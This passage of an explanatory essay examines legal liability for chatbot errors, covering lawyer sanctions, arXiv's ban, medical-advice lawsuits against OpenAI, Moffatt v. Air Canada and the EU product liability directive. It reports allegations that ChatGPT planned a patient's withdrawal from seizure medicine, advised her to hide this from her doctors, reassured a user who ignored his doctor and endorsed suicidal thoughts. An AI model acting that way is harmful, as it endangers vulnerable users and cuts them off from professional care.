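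All of these penalties fell on lawyers, and none on the companies whose chatbots they may have used. This makes sense because checking sources is part of a lawyer's job and those harmed are mostly bystanders. The opponent and the court waste time, and the client may lose the case. A New York judge also worried about the reputations of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote.

### Authors and arXiv

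ArXiv's code of conduct similarly makes each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, however it was produced. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, chair of its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked language model output (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Researchers may still use AI for drafting, editing and analysis (The Next Web).

The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output. Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include citations of nonexistent papers and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

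Dietterich's list of things authors must answer for includes errors and mistakes as well as incorrect references, so it covers wrong mathematics too. But an invented reference is stronger evidence of carelessness, because an author who had tried to read the paper would have found that it didn't exist. An author can make an honest attempt at checking and still miss a sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. An author could therefore receive a ban for one invented reference in an otherwise sound paper, but not for a false theorem, even though the theorem does more damage to the paper.

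It is also unclear how often arXiv can enforce the rule. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but warned that policing it at scale may be impossible. Zhao and colleagues' estimate that nearly four in five invented references got past arXiv's moderators suggests that the experts are right, although it predates the ban. A nonexistent source also doesn't prove that the author used a chatbot. In the dispute over Kyra, the invented precedent came from a Reddit post that a friend had sent to Bonar's client.

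### Advice and unlicensed medicine

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice usually have no professional to check the answer. Several such people sued OpenAI in 2026, and some argue that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, says he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) reports that his lawsuit, which relies on California law, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges almost the opposite, that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI responds that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals,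 according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, filed a wrongful-death suit on 27 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, then planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine over about 25 days and advised her to hide this from her doctors. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. International Business Times UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death. OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care.

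The licence argument helps these plaintiffs because it doesn't seem to require them to point to a false sentence. A plan for stopping a medicine can contain correct arithmetic and still be dangerous. But the argument could also be used against good advice, since a chatbot that correctly sent the headache patient to hospital would also have been giving medical advice. A rule based on licences would therefore forbid some safe answers as well as unsafe ones.

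Wan's parents make a second argument that partly avoids this problem. In OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, the ban on reproducing copyrighted text is a firm rule that users can't override, while the guidance against regulated medical advice has less force. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family says this proves that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. A firm rule about changing prescriptions would be much narrower than a ban on health advice, which could leave people without a warning they need. But the wording would matter, because the rule might still stop a chatbot from telling someone who had run out of a vital medicine to get more at once.

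### The wrongful-death suits

An earlier group of lawsuits concerns GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 of the cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The order was procedural and did not decide whether the allegations are true.

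MLex calls all 12 cases wrongful-death suits, which is too broad. The motion that led to the order discussed eight of the cases, and only five of those involved a death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A lower rate of invented facts would do little to address most of these complaints.

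In the best-known suit, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 at 16, are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denies that it caused his death and attributes the harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It argues that he broke its rules by using the chatbot without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

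The misuse defence resembles the courts' reasoning about lawyers, since both hold the user responsible. It is weaker here because a teenager in distress lacks a lawyer's training, professional duty and access to a database of cases, and because a company can foresee that some of its users will be such teenagers.

OpenAI has a more general defence in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's arguments that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. If courts accept the second argument, plaintiffs would have to use theories such as negligence or unlicensed practice instead of product liability. In late November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the Florida claims as well.

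Governments can avoid some of these difficulties by suing over how a company advertised its chatbot. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

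### A business and its own chatbot

A case against a company whose website chatbot misinformed a customer has already been decided. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

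The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to establish five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost something as a result.

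Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether a customer reads it on a fixed page or in a chat. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another.

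Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, although the case is often treated as one about AI. The reasoning would apply equally to a language model or a simple script, but less clearly to a general chatbot. An airline can reasonably be expected to know its own refund policy, whereas OpenAI doesn't promise that its chatbot knows about airlines or headaches. The second requirement is also hard to apply to advice that leaves something out, although a patient could argue that such advice is misleading.

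The same reasoning could cover arithmetic errors. If the chatbot had stated the policy correctly but miscalculated the refund, its answer would still have been inaccurate, and a customer who bought a ticket because of it would have a similar claim. The airline might have a better defence, though, because customers can redo a sum themselves but rely on the airline to tell them its refund policy.

People don't always redo sums, and the tribunal's decision contains two addition errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which makes C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36. It also added a reduced fare of C$380, charges of C$62.12 and tax of C$22.11 to get C$474.23, when the total is C$464.23. By the tribunal's own method, Moffatt should have received C$670.88 in damages instead of C$650.88. Anyone can find the missing C$20 by adding up the figures in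 the decision, but few people would go to court over it. Many small errors in chatbots' arithmetic probably never reach court either.

### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without requiring the injured person to prove fault. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a start date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 10 December. A chatbot already on sale before then is not covered, although lawyers may argue about whether a large enough update makes it a new product.

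The directive counts software as a product, so OpenAI's argument in Florida would be much harder to make in Europe. It covers these losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

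If someone is injured, compensation can include medical bills and lost income. But a purely financial loss does not create liability under the directive, and only individuals can be compensated, so a company can't claim for its own losses. The three errors can each fall on either side of this line:

| Error | Loss the directive could cover | Loss it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | a patient's injury after a doctor relied on a nonexistent drug trial | a lawyer's fine |
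| Dangerous advice | poisoning from a harmful salt substitute | savings lost on a bad investment |
| Wrong mathematics | a child's injury from a miscalculated dose | overpaid interest on a loan |

Most claims will probably concern dangerous advice, because it can injure people most directly, while invented citations usually make people lose time, money and reputation. But the directive distinguishes errors by the kind of loss they cause. Moffatt's claim would fail under it because the loss was only money, even though the chatbot's statement was plainly false. Claimants could still use national contract and negligence laws.

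Some of OpenAI's American defences would also be weaker under the directive. A contract can't exclude this liability, and according to the directive's introduction, a warning does not make a defective product safe. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including the foreseeable behaviour of children. However, a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and a model is not defective merely because a better one has been released. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or link if it is likely and technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

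The biggest uncertainty is whether a chatbot's answer counts as the behaviour of software or as information. The directive's introduction excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the rules. An e-book that recommended a poisonous salt substitute would therefore be exempt, and a developer could argue that the same advice from a chatbot should be too. But the introduction also says that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. That seems to fit a chatbot better than a book, but no court can have applied the directive to a chatbot yet.
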